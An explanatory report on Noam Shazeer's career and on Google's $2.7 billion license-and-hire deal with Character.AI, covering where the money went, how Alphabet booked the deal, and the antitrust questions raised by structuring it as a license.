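# Google's $2.7 billion Character.AI deal and Noam Shazeer's departure for OpenAI

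## Who is Noam Shazeer, and why did he leave Google in 2021?

Noam Shazeer is an American computer scientist who helped invent the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). He has joined and left Google three times. After his second departure, in 2021, he co-founded the chatbot startup Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and made him a co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models. In June 2026, he announced that he was going to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Google's main rivals. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), he was one of two high-profile researchers to leave Google DeepMind, the unit that develops Gemini, within a week. His case is useful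 for judging whether such deals keep researchers, because Google paid so much and kept him for less than two years.

### Early work at Google

Shazeer studied math and computer science at Duke University and began graduate school at Berkeley. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he sent Google a résumé on a whim in 2000 because it was his favorite search engine. He expected to stay briefly and earn enough money to work on AI by himself. He joined at the end of that year, and Google assigned him Jeff Dean, now its chief scientist, as a mentor.

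In 2001 he built his first well-known project, a spelling corrector for search queries. It used a simple language model, which is a set of statistics about which words tend to occur together, to work out what a person probably meant to type. Dean told Patel he tried every butchered query he could think of, including "scrumbled uggs Bundict", and the program got the right answer each time.

Shazeer spent a few years away from Google before his 2021 departure, although press accounts, including NDTV's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Rehire AI Genius To Co-Lead Gemini*, often credit him with 21 years there by then. He told Patel that he went back one day in 2012 to have lunch with his wife, happened to sit next to Dean and the early members of Google Brain, a research group working on neural networks, and decided to join them. In *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025), he said he "got hooked" on language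 modeling in 2015. The task is easy to state (give a probability for each possible next word), and the training data is nearly unlimited. He also thought that a program that did it very well could do almost anything else.

Two of his papers from 2017 explain most of his reputation. A neural network normally uses all its parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training, on every input, so a larger network needs more computation. In the earlier paper, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) divided part of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and added a gating network that picks a few of them for each word. Engineers call this a sparse mixture-of-experts model. The largest network in one experiment had 4,096 experts and used 4 at a time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of ordinary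 networks doing about the same amount of computation.

In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer couldn't work on all the words at once. For each word, a transformer computes how much weight to give every other word, and during training it does this for the whole sentence in parallel. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than 2 points on BLEU, the standard translation score.

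A footnote in that paper lists what each author did. Shazeer proposed the formula for the weights, the idea of running several such computations side by side, and a way of marking each word's position that needs no extra parameters. The footnote credits Jakob Uszkoreit with the original idea of replacing the older networks with attention. Shazeer told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he remembers hearing colleagues discuss it in a hallway and answering "Heck yeah!" All eight authors claimed equal credit. Patel introduced Shazeer as the person most responsible for the current AI revolution, but Shazeer said in the same conversation that the idea had been partly in the air.

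Still, AI companies have a clear reason to compete for him. Both papers are about getting more out of the same hardware, and he continued this work afterward. His keynote also lists multi-query attention and speculative decoding, two methods for running trained models faster. For a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, even a modest saving can be worth more than a very large salary.

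### Meena, LaMDA and the refusal to release

By 2018 Shazeer was arguing that language models should be far larger. His slides from that year, which he showed again in the 2025 keynote, compare articles about Abraham Lincoln by two transformers trained on Wikipedia. The article from the 33-million-parameter model described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The one from the 5-billion-parameter model was a passable biography of a lawyer and politician, although it listed him as the 19th president instead of the 16th.

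Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who had joined Google in 2016, wanted to use this kind of research to build a chatbot. He started it as a side project, using the 20% of working time that Google let employees spend on their own ideas, and persuaded colleagues to give him their 20% as well. De Freitas, then publishing under the surname Adiwardana, was the first author of the January 2020 paper that introduced the chatbot, called Meena.

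Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people chat with it about anything they liked. Judges then marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a bot that answers "I don't know" to everything makes sense most of the time. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% each for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two older chatbots. Across many versions of Meena, those that predicted text better also scored higher with the judges. Engineers already knew how to improve prediction, largely by making models bigger, so the result suggested a fairly direct way to build a chatbot that talked like a person.

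News reports usually describe Meena as the joint work of De Freitas and Shazeer. But Shazeer is not among the paper's eleven authors, who thank him for feedback and help, so his part in the first version was probably smaller than those reports imply. He still had high hopes for Meena, predicting in an internal memo that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. He also co-wrote *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes Meena's successor, a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The team trained it for nearly 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own AI chips.

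The two men began pressing Google to release the chatbot around 2020 and quit after management stalled, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. They asked for a public demonstration and for the chatbot to be added to Google Assistant. Digital Trends, summarizing the same report, adds that executives said the system fell short of Google's standards for the "safety and fairness" of AI. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, gave another reason in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. He said the company worried about its public image and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

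Many people now regard the refusal as a blunder. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reported that description of LaMDA from Mustafa Suleyman, who helped with the model at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said the company was too timid about releasing AI applications. Both men spoke after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed how many people wanted such a product. Nobody at Google could have known that in 2020 or 2021.

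The executives' worry also had some technical basis. In a paper that Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote, Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety and factual accuracy. Further training on human ratings and access to a search tool helped a good deal, but the model stayed below human level on both measures. A chatbot that talks fluently but gets facts wrong is a serious problem for a company whose main product is a search engine. It is a much smaller problem for a startup that sells conversation with made-up characters, the business the two researchers went into.

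### Character.AI before the deal

Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, with Shazeer as chief executive, and opened a test version to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Users create a character by writing a short description and a greeting, and can then publish it for anyone to talk to. Some characters imitate celebrities such as Elon Musk, and others come from fiction. Early ones also included language tutors and coding instructors. Romantic role-play soon became a large part of the site's use. By 2024 users had created about 18 million characters, and people aged 18 to 24 accounted for 56% of the website's traffic, according to Quartz. The site had about 3.5 million visitors a day in January 2024. Most paid nothing, though the company had introduced a $9.99-a-month subscription in May 2023.

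Sources disagree about how much money Character.AI raised. Quartz reports about $150 million, which the company raised in March 2023 at a valuation of about $1 billion. Other accounts report $193 million because they include a first round of $43 million from around the time of the founding.

The company built its own language models, so part of that money went into training them. A single training run was affordable. *Noam Shazeer*, a profile on a website that collects interviews with chief executives, puts the computing cost of the company's model at about $2 million, though the profile is a summary and so weaker evidence than a company account. The figure is at least plausible, because Shazeer had told The Batch that training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, would cost on the order of $1 million at the prices of the time, and LaMDA took only slightly more computation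 than GPT-3. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the cost of answering millions of people every day.

The larger difficulty was probably the size of Character.AI's competitors. Quartz reported in 2024 that Google planned to spend $12 billion a quarter to stay ahead in AI. At that rate, Google would take about a day and a half to spend as much as Character.AI had ever raised. NDTV reported that Google held talks in 2023 about investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the startup. By 2024 Character.AI had begun to flounder, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*, and Google made it a different kind of offer.

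### Acquihires, license-and-hire deals and vesting

An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. The buyer may have little use for the company's product and may shut it down. In a license-and-hire deal, which journalists also call a reverse acquihire, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup, which continues under its remaining staff. Google made this kind of deal with Character.AI. The license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its technology and license it to others.

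Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares or cash become an employee's own. Suppose a company promises a researcher $4 million in shares, a quarter of which vests at the end of each year. If the researcher leaves after two years, they keep $2 million. They forfeit the other $2 million, which is unvested, though a new employer may offer to make up the loss.

### Timeline, 2000 to December 2026

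- Late 2000: Shazeer joins Google.
- 2001: He builds a spelling corrector for Google's search engine.
- 2012: He returns to Google after a few years away and joins Google Brain.
- January 2017: Shazeer and six co-authors publish their paper on sparse mixture-of-experts models.
- June 2017: Shazeer and seven co-authors publish the transformer paper.
- January 2020: Google researchers introduce Meena.
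- May 2021: Google announces LaMDA, without releasing it to the public.
- November 2021: Shazeer and De Freitas, having left Google, found Character.AI.
- September 2022: Character.AI opens its test version to the public.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot that runs on LaMDA and later takes the name Gemini.
- March 2023: Character.AI raises $150 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.
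- Early August 2024: Google licenses Character.AI's technology and hires Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their research team.
- Late August 2024: Google makes Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.
- November 2025: Character.AI stops users under 18 from chatting with its characters.
- January 2026: Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits from families who say that its chatbots harmed their children.
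- June 2026: Shazeer announces that he is leaving Google for OpenAI.
- October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy and agrees to sell assets to Disney for $20 million.

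## What did Google buy in August 2024, and who received the $2.7 billion?

On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that it would license its language models to Google and that both its founders were returning there. Google paid the startup $2.7 billion in cash, and the startup used most of it to buy out its shareholders. Shazeer, probably the largest shareholder, reportedly stood to receive $750 million to $1 billion. That money was for shares he already owned, and there is no public evidence that he had to stay at Google to keep it.

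### The license and the researchers

Google got a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's language models but acquired no shares in the startup. The license covered the startup's "current" models, according to a company blog post quoted in TMTPost's *Founders of Character.AI Rejoin Google in Acquisition Deal*. Alphabet (2024), Google's parent company, described the license the same way in its third-quarter 2024 report. Alphabet changed the wording to "then current" in its annual report, so Google probably has no right to models that Character.AI built later. Dominic Perella, the startup's general counsel, became interim chief executive and later told the Financial Times that Character.AI still owned all of its technology, according to EM360Tech.

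About 30 researchers moved to Google with the founders and about 140 employees stayed behind, according to TechYes' *Google takes another startup out of the AI race*, a copy of a report from The Verge. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reports that more than two dozen researchers moved, and *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports 30 out of a staff of roughly 130. Google took between 18% and 23% of the employees, depending on which total is right. Griffith and Metz put the share at roughly 20% in *New AI deal*, which first appeared in The New York Times.

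Character.AI lost more than these percentages suggest. The people who left were the founders' research team, who knew how to build the company's models, while most of those who stayed worked on the product and its users.

The deal seems to have come together quickly. TechYes reports that Shazeer and his team were still interviewing candidates for chief product officer and chief operating officer about a week before the announcement, which suggests he did not expect to leave so soon.

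### Why reports gave $2.5 billion, $2.7 billion and $3 billion

The $2.5 billion figure is a valuation, the price of one share times the total number of shares. Character.AI's leaders told staff that investors would get about $88 a share, about 2.5 times the price investors paid in March 2023, according to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*, which excerpts a report by The Information. At that price, a $2.5 billion valuation implies about 28 million shares. A buyer of only a tenth of them would pay $250 million, so the valuation alone doesn't show how much money was paid.

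The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that Google had paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion, and Alphabet confirmed it in its third-quarter report.

Griffith and Metz had given a higher figure in August, when two people with knowledge of the deal told them that Google had agreed to pay $3 billion. That figure may have included the value of a claim on the startup that Google gave up, as well as cash. Google had earlier financed Character.AI partly through convertible debt, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, and Alphabet reported that it canceled its "convertible instruments" as part of the deal.

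TMTPost also mentions a $5 billion valuation from September 2023. But PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns* (2024) says that number came up in talks with investors, and TechYes gives $1 billion as the last known valuation before the deal. The investors therefore made a good profit, but received about half of what the company had apparently hoped to be worth a year earlier.

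### How Alphabet booked the deal

Alphabet bought no shares and structured the deal as a license, which probably helped it avoid a long antitrust review. It still recorded the transaction as a business combination, the accounting category for taking control of a business. That classification doesn't determine whether the deal was a merger under competition law.

Alphabet added $2.7 billion of goodwill and $413 million of intangible assets to its books. Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer subtracts the value of everything it can identify separately, such as software, patents and licenses. US accounting rules don't let a buyer list a newly hired workforce as a separate asset, so any value Alphabet placed on the researchers is in the goodwill.

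The two amounts add up to about $3.1 billion, roughly $400 million more than Google paid in cash. The canceled convertible instruments probably explain the gap, though Alphabet did not publish their value. A gap of that size is plausible because CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* mentions reports that Google was investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the startup. If so, the full price was about $3.1 billion, close to The New York Times's figure of $3 billion.

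Alphabet didn't itemize the $413 million either. It probably includes the license, so Alphabet valued the technology it licensed at no more than about 13% of the full price. The remaining 87% is goodwill, the amount left over. It isn't an estimate of what Shazeer or his team was worth, because it also includes any benefit Google expected for its existing products and any overpayment.

Alphabet assigned almost nine-tenths of its new goodwill to Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, and the rest to Google Cloud. It reported that the goodwill is tax-deductible. At the federal rate of 21%, the deduction would save Alphabet around $570 million, normally spread over 15 years. Alphabet earned $26.3 billion in that quarter, almost ten times the cash payment.

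### Who received the money

Alphabet says it paid the cash to Character.AI, which then paid its shareholders, though several reports describe Google as buying out the startup's investors. The shareholders received about $2.5 billion, according to OODA Loop's *The New A.I. Deal*, which summarizes the article by Griffith and Metz. That equals the company's whole valuation, so the founders and employees must have cashed in their shares along with the investors.

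OODA Loop puts Shazeer's stake at 30% to 40% and his proceeds at $750 million to $1 billion. Those proceeds are exactly 30% and 40% of $2.5 billion, so someone probably multiplied his stake by the valuation, and the estimate is only as reliable as the reported stake. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* says the Wall Street Journal reported that he made hundreds of millions of dollars, an unusual result for a founder who had neither sold his company nor taken it public. Nobody has reported the size of De Freitas's stake.

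Investors in the March 2023 round, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, put in $150 million. At 2.5 times the price they paid, they would have received roughly $375 million after 17 months. Earlier investors bought their shares for less, so they presumably made a larger multiple, but their total holding isn't public.

Employees received cash for their vested shares at the same valuation as the investors. According to TechYes, they would also receive that price for their remaining shares as those vested. TMTPost adds that the license money would fund these payments only until July 2026.

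The employees also became the owners of the company. Perella told the Financial Times that Character.AI had used the deal to buy out its investors and spread ownership among its staff, which he thought might be unheard of in Silicon Valley. EM360Tech likens the arrangement to a cooperative and reports that Perella's own stake was below 10%. Employees who stayed could therefore be paid a known cash price for their old shares and later gain from their new stake, though that second gain was uncertain because the company had just lost its founders and its research team.

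Subtracting $2.5 billion from $2.7 billion leaves about $200 million for Character.AI itself. Both figures are rounded, so the true amount could be from $100 million to $300 million. Perella said the deal left the company with enough money for 18 months, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. Over that period, $200 million would cover about $11 million a month in spending beyond subscription revenue.

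| Recipient | Amount | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, from Google | $2.7 billion in cash | Reported by Alphabet |
| All shareholders, from Character.AI | About $2.5 billion | Reported by OODA Loop |
| Shazeer's part of the $2.5 billion | $750 million to $1 billion | Reported by OODA Loop; matches his reported stake multiplied by the valuation |
| March 2023 investors' part | About $375 million | Inferred: $150 million × 2.5 |
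| De Freitas, earlier investors and employees together | About $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion | Inferred: the rest of the $2.5 billion |
| Character.AI, to keep | About $200 million | Inferred: $2.7 billion minus $2.5 billion |
| Google's canceled claim on Character.AI | About $400 million, not in cash | Inferred from the assets that Alphabet booked |

The lower half of the table is less certain because it is unclear whether the $2.5 billion included employees' unvested shares. Valuations usually include them, and if this one did, part of the $2.5 billion reached employees gradually over two years. If it covered only vested shares, Character.AI had to pay for the rest out of the $200 million, which left less to run the business.

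### Evidence that Google mainly wanted Shazeer

People inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Slashdot excerpts. The official reason was to license the technology. An abstract of the article in the library catalogue of the Czech Academy of Sciences calls his return an "added condition" of the license. That may be overstated, because the part of the article that Slashdot reproduces uses the weaker word "component". So it isn't certain that the contract made the license depend on him. Still, it is hard to believe that Google would have paid $2.7 billion if he had declined to return.

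Google's statements fit this account. TMTPost reports that a spokesperson welcomed back "Noam, a preeminent researcher in machine learning" and mentioned the others only as "a small number of his colleagues". The spokesperson did not name De Freitas. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, sent his staff a memo on the day of the announcement. According to TechYes, he promised more details on how "Noam and his team" would fit in and said they would help speed up work on Gemini.

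The models, by contrast, were a weak reason to pay so much. Google's license was non-exclusive, so it didn't keep them from Google's rivals. Character.AI also planned to rely on them less. Its leaders told staff that they would replace the in-house models with open-source ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, while the blog post promised only greater use of outside models alongside the company's own. Either way, Character.AI would hardly have made such plans if its models had been worth billions of dollars. The report that TechYes copied speculated that Google would do nothing with them.

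Google also got De Freitas and about 30 researchers, so the $2.7 billion was not the price of Shazeer alone. Spread evenly over all 32 people, the payment comes to about $84 million each. Much of the cash went to investors and employees who never joined Google. Shazeer could have resigned and taken an ordinary job at Google, which would have cost Google far less. But the investors, who had put in close to $200 million, would then have owned most of a company without its founders or its research team. Paying them off probably removed their main reason to fight the move.

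Some experts thought the price was too high. The Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning, quoted by Tangermann in Futurism, doubted that anyone could be worth so much more than other researchers: "Is he 20 times as good as other people?" Google paid about four times the $650 million that, according to Tech Monitor, Microsoft had spent on a similar deal with the startup Inflection five months earlier.

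Most of the money was the price of a company with millions of users, though Manning asks about it as if it were pay for Shazeer's work. Google may also have had competition. TechYes reports that Character.AI held informal talks with other potential buyers, including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The price is less strange as the cost of getting a leading researcher and his team before a rival did than as one person's salary.

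### How much depended on Shazeer staying

Money helps to keep a researcher only if the researcher would lose some of it by leaving. A payment for shares doesn't normally depend on the seller staying in a job. Unless a contract provided otherwise, Shazeer could have quit Google the day after Character.AI bought his stake and kept the proceeds.

Buyers sometimes hold back part of a founder's proceeds and release it over several years, on condition that the founder stays. No published account of this deal mentions such an arrangement for Shazeer.

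Alphabet's accounts are another reason to doubt that there was a large retention payment. Under the accounting rules Alphabet applied, money that a person would forfeit by quitting counts as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price. Alphabet put the purchase price at about $3.1 billion. If the canceled convertible instruments were worth $400 million, the other $2.7 billion was the entire cash payment, so none of that cash was retention pay.

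This argument depends on the value of the canceled instruments, which Alphabet hasn't published. If they were worth more than $400 million, less of the cash was purchase price and some of it could have been retention pay. But at the end of 2023, Alphabet's convertible notes from all companies had a total book value of $921 million. Even if all of them had come from Character.AI, about $2.2 billion of the cash would still have been purchase price, leaving at most about $500 million that could have depended on anyone staying. That limit isn't exact, because the notes may have been worth more than their book value and Google may have lent the startup more in 2024.

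The payments for employees' unvested shares are the only part of the deal known to have rewarded people for staying. They gave those who remained at Character.AI a reason not to quit before July 2026. It is unclear whether the researchers who moved to Google kept the right to these payments, or whether Shazeer had any unvested shares. He announced his departure for OpenAI in June 2026, about a month before the payments were due to end, but no public information connects the two dates.

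Google presumably gave Shazeer a salary and Alphabet shares, separately from the $2.7 billion. Alphabet's share awards generally vest over four years. If an award vested evenly, someone who left after 22 months would forfeit slightly more than half of it. The size and vesting schedule of any award to Shazeer are not public, because US rules require Alphabet to publish individual pay only for its directors and a few top executives.

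Neither company has published the contracts, so the public doesn't know how long the license lasts or what it allows Google to do with the models. The public also doesn't know whether Shazeer promised to stay for a minimum time, or whether Google could recover any money if he left early.

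## Why was the deal a license rather than an acquisition?

Google has not publicly explained why it licensed Character.AI's technology instead of buying the company. The most likely reason is that a purchase would have required Google to notify the US government and wait for a review, while a non-exclusive license combined with job offers probably did not. The license was also quicker, and it let Google leave behind a product and employees it had little use for. However, Google did not get ownership of the company or the right to keep rivals from using Character.AI's models.

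### How US merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the government about large acquisitions before they complete them. The text is in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a section of the official code of US laws. If Google had bought Character.AI for $2.7 billion, the review would have gone like this:

1. Both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share the work of enforcing antitrust law. The duty applies to deals above a certain size, $133.9 million in 2026 according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The figure rises with the size of the economy, so it was probably a little lower in 2024. Google's payment was about 20 times as large.
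2. The companies wait 30 days. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem.
3. During those 30 days, either agency can demand more documents and testimony, which lawyers call a second request. The companies must then wait until they have supplied everything, and for up to 30 days after that.
4. If an agency believes that the purchase may substantially lessen competition, it can ask a federal court to block it. Otherwise the companies may go ahead.

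The Justice Department approved 99.5% of the mergers it reviewed in fiscal year 2025, according to an official's speech cited in comments to the agencies by CCIA (2026), a trade group whose members include Google. But that figure covers every industry, and a purchase by Google would have attracted more attention than most deals.

The agencies can also challenge a deal after it closes, whether or not the companies had to report it, so avoiding notification doesn't make a deal legal. But the government may not learn of the deal until the money has been paid and the employees have changed jobs, when a court can do much less about it.

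The statute sets the fine for failing to notify at up to $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or about $3.7 million a year. For a company of Google's size, the fine matters far less than the delay and the chance of losing in court.

### Why a license and job offers may not need notification

The act covers acquisitions of "voting securities or assets", and Google could argue that it acquired neither. Character.AI used Google's money to buy back its shareholders' stakes, so no shares passed to Google. As for the researchers, CCIA argues that employees aren't assets, because human labor is not a commodity under antitrust law.

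FTC staff treat an exclusive license as the transfer of an asset only if even the owner gives up the right to use the technology, and they don't treat a non-exclusive license as one. In 1999, lawyers for a company buying rights to an anxiety drug for about $15.1 million told FTC staff that they had left some non-exclusive patent licenses out of their valuation. This brought the total below the $15 million filing threshold of the time, and the staff agreed that the company didn't have to file.

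This helps to explain why Google accepted a non-exclusive license. An exclusive license would have kept the models from rivals, but it might have required a filing, and it would have stopped Character.AI from running its own service on the models.

Google's convertible loans to the startup raised a similar problem. Converting them into voting shares might have required notifying regulators, and Google canceled them instead.

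The argument has two weak points. The staff's guidance is informal and doesn't bind the FTC's commissioners, and the 1999 case did not involve hiring a research team. A rule against avoidance also requires officials to disregard any "device" that companies use to avoid notification and to judge the deal by its substance. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), quote the rule in a letter to the two agencies.

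In substance, the deal looked a lot like an acquisition. Character.AI's investors sold their shares, its founders and research team went to Google, and Alphabet recorded a business combination in its accounts. CCIA replies that the rule doesn't apply when companies have legitimate business reasons for combining a license with job offers, neither of which they would have to report separately. Whether the rule applies therefore depends largely on why Google structured the deal this way, and the best evidence of that is probably in internal documents Google hasn't released.

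### Google's other reasons

One advantage of a license was speed. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the chatbot startup Inflection in March 2024, and it employed Inflection's team during the five and a half months that the UK competition authority took to decide whether to object. If Google had bought Character.AI and received a second request (a demand for more information from US antitrust regulators), Shazeer might have spent a similar period running a startup he was about to leave.

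A license also leaves a startup's debts, contracts and lawsuits with the startup, whereas the buyer of a whole company normally takes them on. This made Character.AI risky to buy, because romantic role-play with chatbots made up much of its use. The license turned out to give Google limited protection, because families who said the chatbots had harmed their children sued Google as well.

Google already had its own chatbot, Gemini, so it had little need for a second one. Microsoft gave the same reason for not buying Inflection, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft said it had already built its Copilot chatbot and didn't want Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark. It had an obvious interest in telling a regulator this, but the explanation is believable and fits Google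 equally well.

The timing was also bad for a merger filing. Google would have been asking the Justice Department to approve its purchase of a popular AI startup while the department was suing it in two monopoly cases. On August 5, 2024, three days after Character.AI announced the deal, a federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. The other case, about advertising technology, went to trial the next month, and the department won it in 2025.

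The Justice Department wanted more control over such purchases, and later asked the judge in the search case to let the government examine any AI acquisition by Google, even one too small to require notification. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and imposed only modest limits on its contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The department appealed in February 2026.

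### The Justice Department's inquiry into the deal

In May 2025, the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid merger review, and officials had recently told the company so, according to unnamed sources cited in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025). The civil inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. A Google spokesperson said that the company was happy to answer questions, that it had "no ownership stake" in Character.AI and that the startup remained separate.

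The spokesperson's answer is about who owns Character.AI, which nobody disputed. It doesn't settle whether Google chose a license to avoid a filing or whether the deal harmed competition.

No outcome of the inquiry had become public by early December 2026. Warren and colleagues described it as still open in their February 2026 letter, but they cited only the press report from the previous May, so they may have known nothing newer. The department doesn't always announce when it drops an investigation.

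Even if the department won a case now, a court could undo very little. Shazeer has left for OpenAI, Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy, and the former investors have had their money for more than two years. A fine for failing to notify is still possible. The inquiry probably matters most for future deals, because other companies would learn from a ruling on the avoidance rule whether they can safely copy this one.

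### How regulators have treated similar deals

The UK's competition authority, the CMA, has given the clearest answer so far on whether hiring a team can count as a merger, in a case involving Microsoft and the startup Inflection. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's employees. According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, it paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Microsoft also increased Inflection's line of credit and lent it engineers for a transition period.

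In September 2024 the CMA, the UK competition regulator, decided that the Inflection deal was a merger under UK law. The law applies when two "enterprises" stop being distinct, and an enterprise can be only part of a business's activities. AI models quickly become obsolete unless someone keeps developing them, so the CMA regarded the development team as the core of an AI business. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may fall under its merger powers. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and competitors didn't see it as much of a threat.

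That reasoning might also have applied to Google's deal. Google hired a much smaller share of the staff than Microsoft did, but it took the people who built the models. Character.AI was also popular enough that a regulator would have found it harder to dismiss as a minor competitor. Still, the decision has no force in the United States, where the law on notification refers to assets and shares.

US regulators have asked many questions about license-and-hire deals, but they had not taken action against any of them by May 2026, according to CCIA. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and made informal inquiries into Amazon's deal with Adept. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on AI partnerships. Warren and colleagues cite the report as a warning that such partnerships could entrench the largest companies, while CCIA says the report found no systemic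 problem with license-and-hire deals. The report covered partnerships between cloud-computing companies and AI developers, so it is weak evidence for either side.

In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine whether companies used deals of this kind to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that he ruled out a single rule for all such deals but said guidance might follow.

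In March the two agencies asked the public whether they should change the notification rules. They had seen more unreported deals that in practice removed a competitor, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). Some of these deals combined licenses with hiring and left a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were considering changes to cover such hiring and some non-exclusive licenses, the two main parts of Google's deal. This suggests they weren't sure the existing rules applied.

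In June, Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to unwind. He was still studying whether the agency's powers were sufficient. He also told companies, "You don't need to do this anymore," and promised not to hold up lawful mergers. The Justice Department has since announced a faster form of merger review, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

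If slow reviews were the main reason for license-and-hire deals, such deals should now become less common, but it is too early to tell. The chipmaker Nvidia made a $20 billion license-and-hire deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025, but it later agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outright for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether that purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia probably had to buy the company, since a license and some new employees wouldn't have given it the website.

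### The arguments for and against these deals

Warren and colleagues call the deals de facto mergers that let the largest companies gather talent and technology without the usual review. They expect the deals to raise prices and reduce innovation. One of their examples is Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of it and hired its chief executive. Within weeks Scale AI had cut 200 jobs, and Google, its largest customer, ended the relationship because Scale AI now seemed to be part of a competitor. The case shows how a startup can lose much of its business while remaining legally independent, although Meta's stake made it more than a license-and-hire deal.

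FTC commissioner Mark Meador also worries that companies may hire researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals, a practice he described as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", according to WilmerHale. This doesn't fit Google's deal very well, because Google put Shazeer in charge of its most important AI project. Ferguson told MLex that competition among language models was so strong that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. But a deal can weaken competition even if nobody intends it to. After Google's deal, Character.AI planned to rely less on its own models and more on other companies' models.

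Supporters of these deals point out that the startup keeps its technology and can license it to anyone, and that employees are free to take better jobs. CCIA describes the deals as a "soft landing" for startups that can't afford to grow on their own. Investors who get their money back can fund new companies. Character.AI fits this description fairly well. It had far less money to spend than Google, but its investors made a good profit.

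However, an ordinary acquisition would also have paid the investors and moved the researchers to Google. These benefits are a good reason to let startups sell to large companies, but a weak reason to let the buyers skip merger notification. *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules*, an article from the startup advocacy group Engine, argues more convincingly that startups will choose whatever exits remain when acquisitions become more expensive and uncertain. That is probably true, but it implies that companies choose licenses partly because of merger review.

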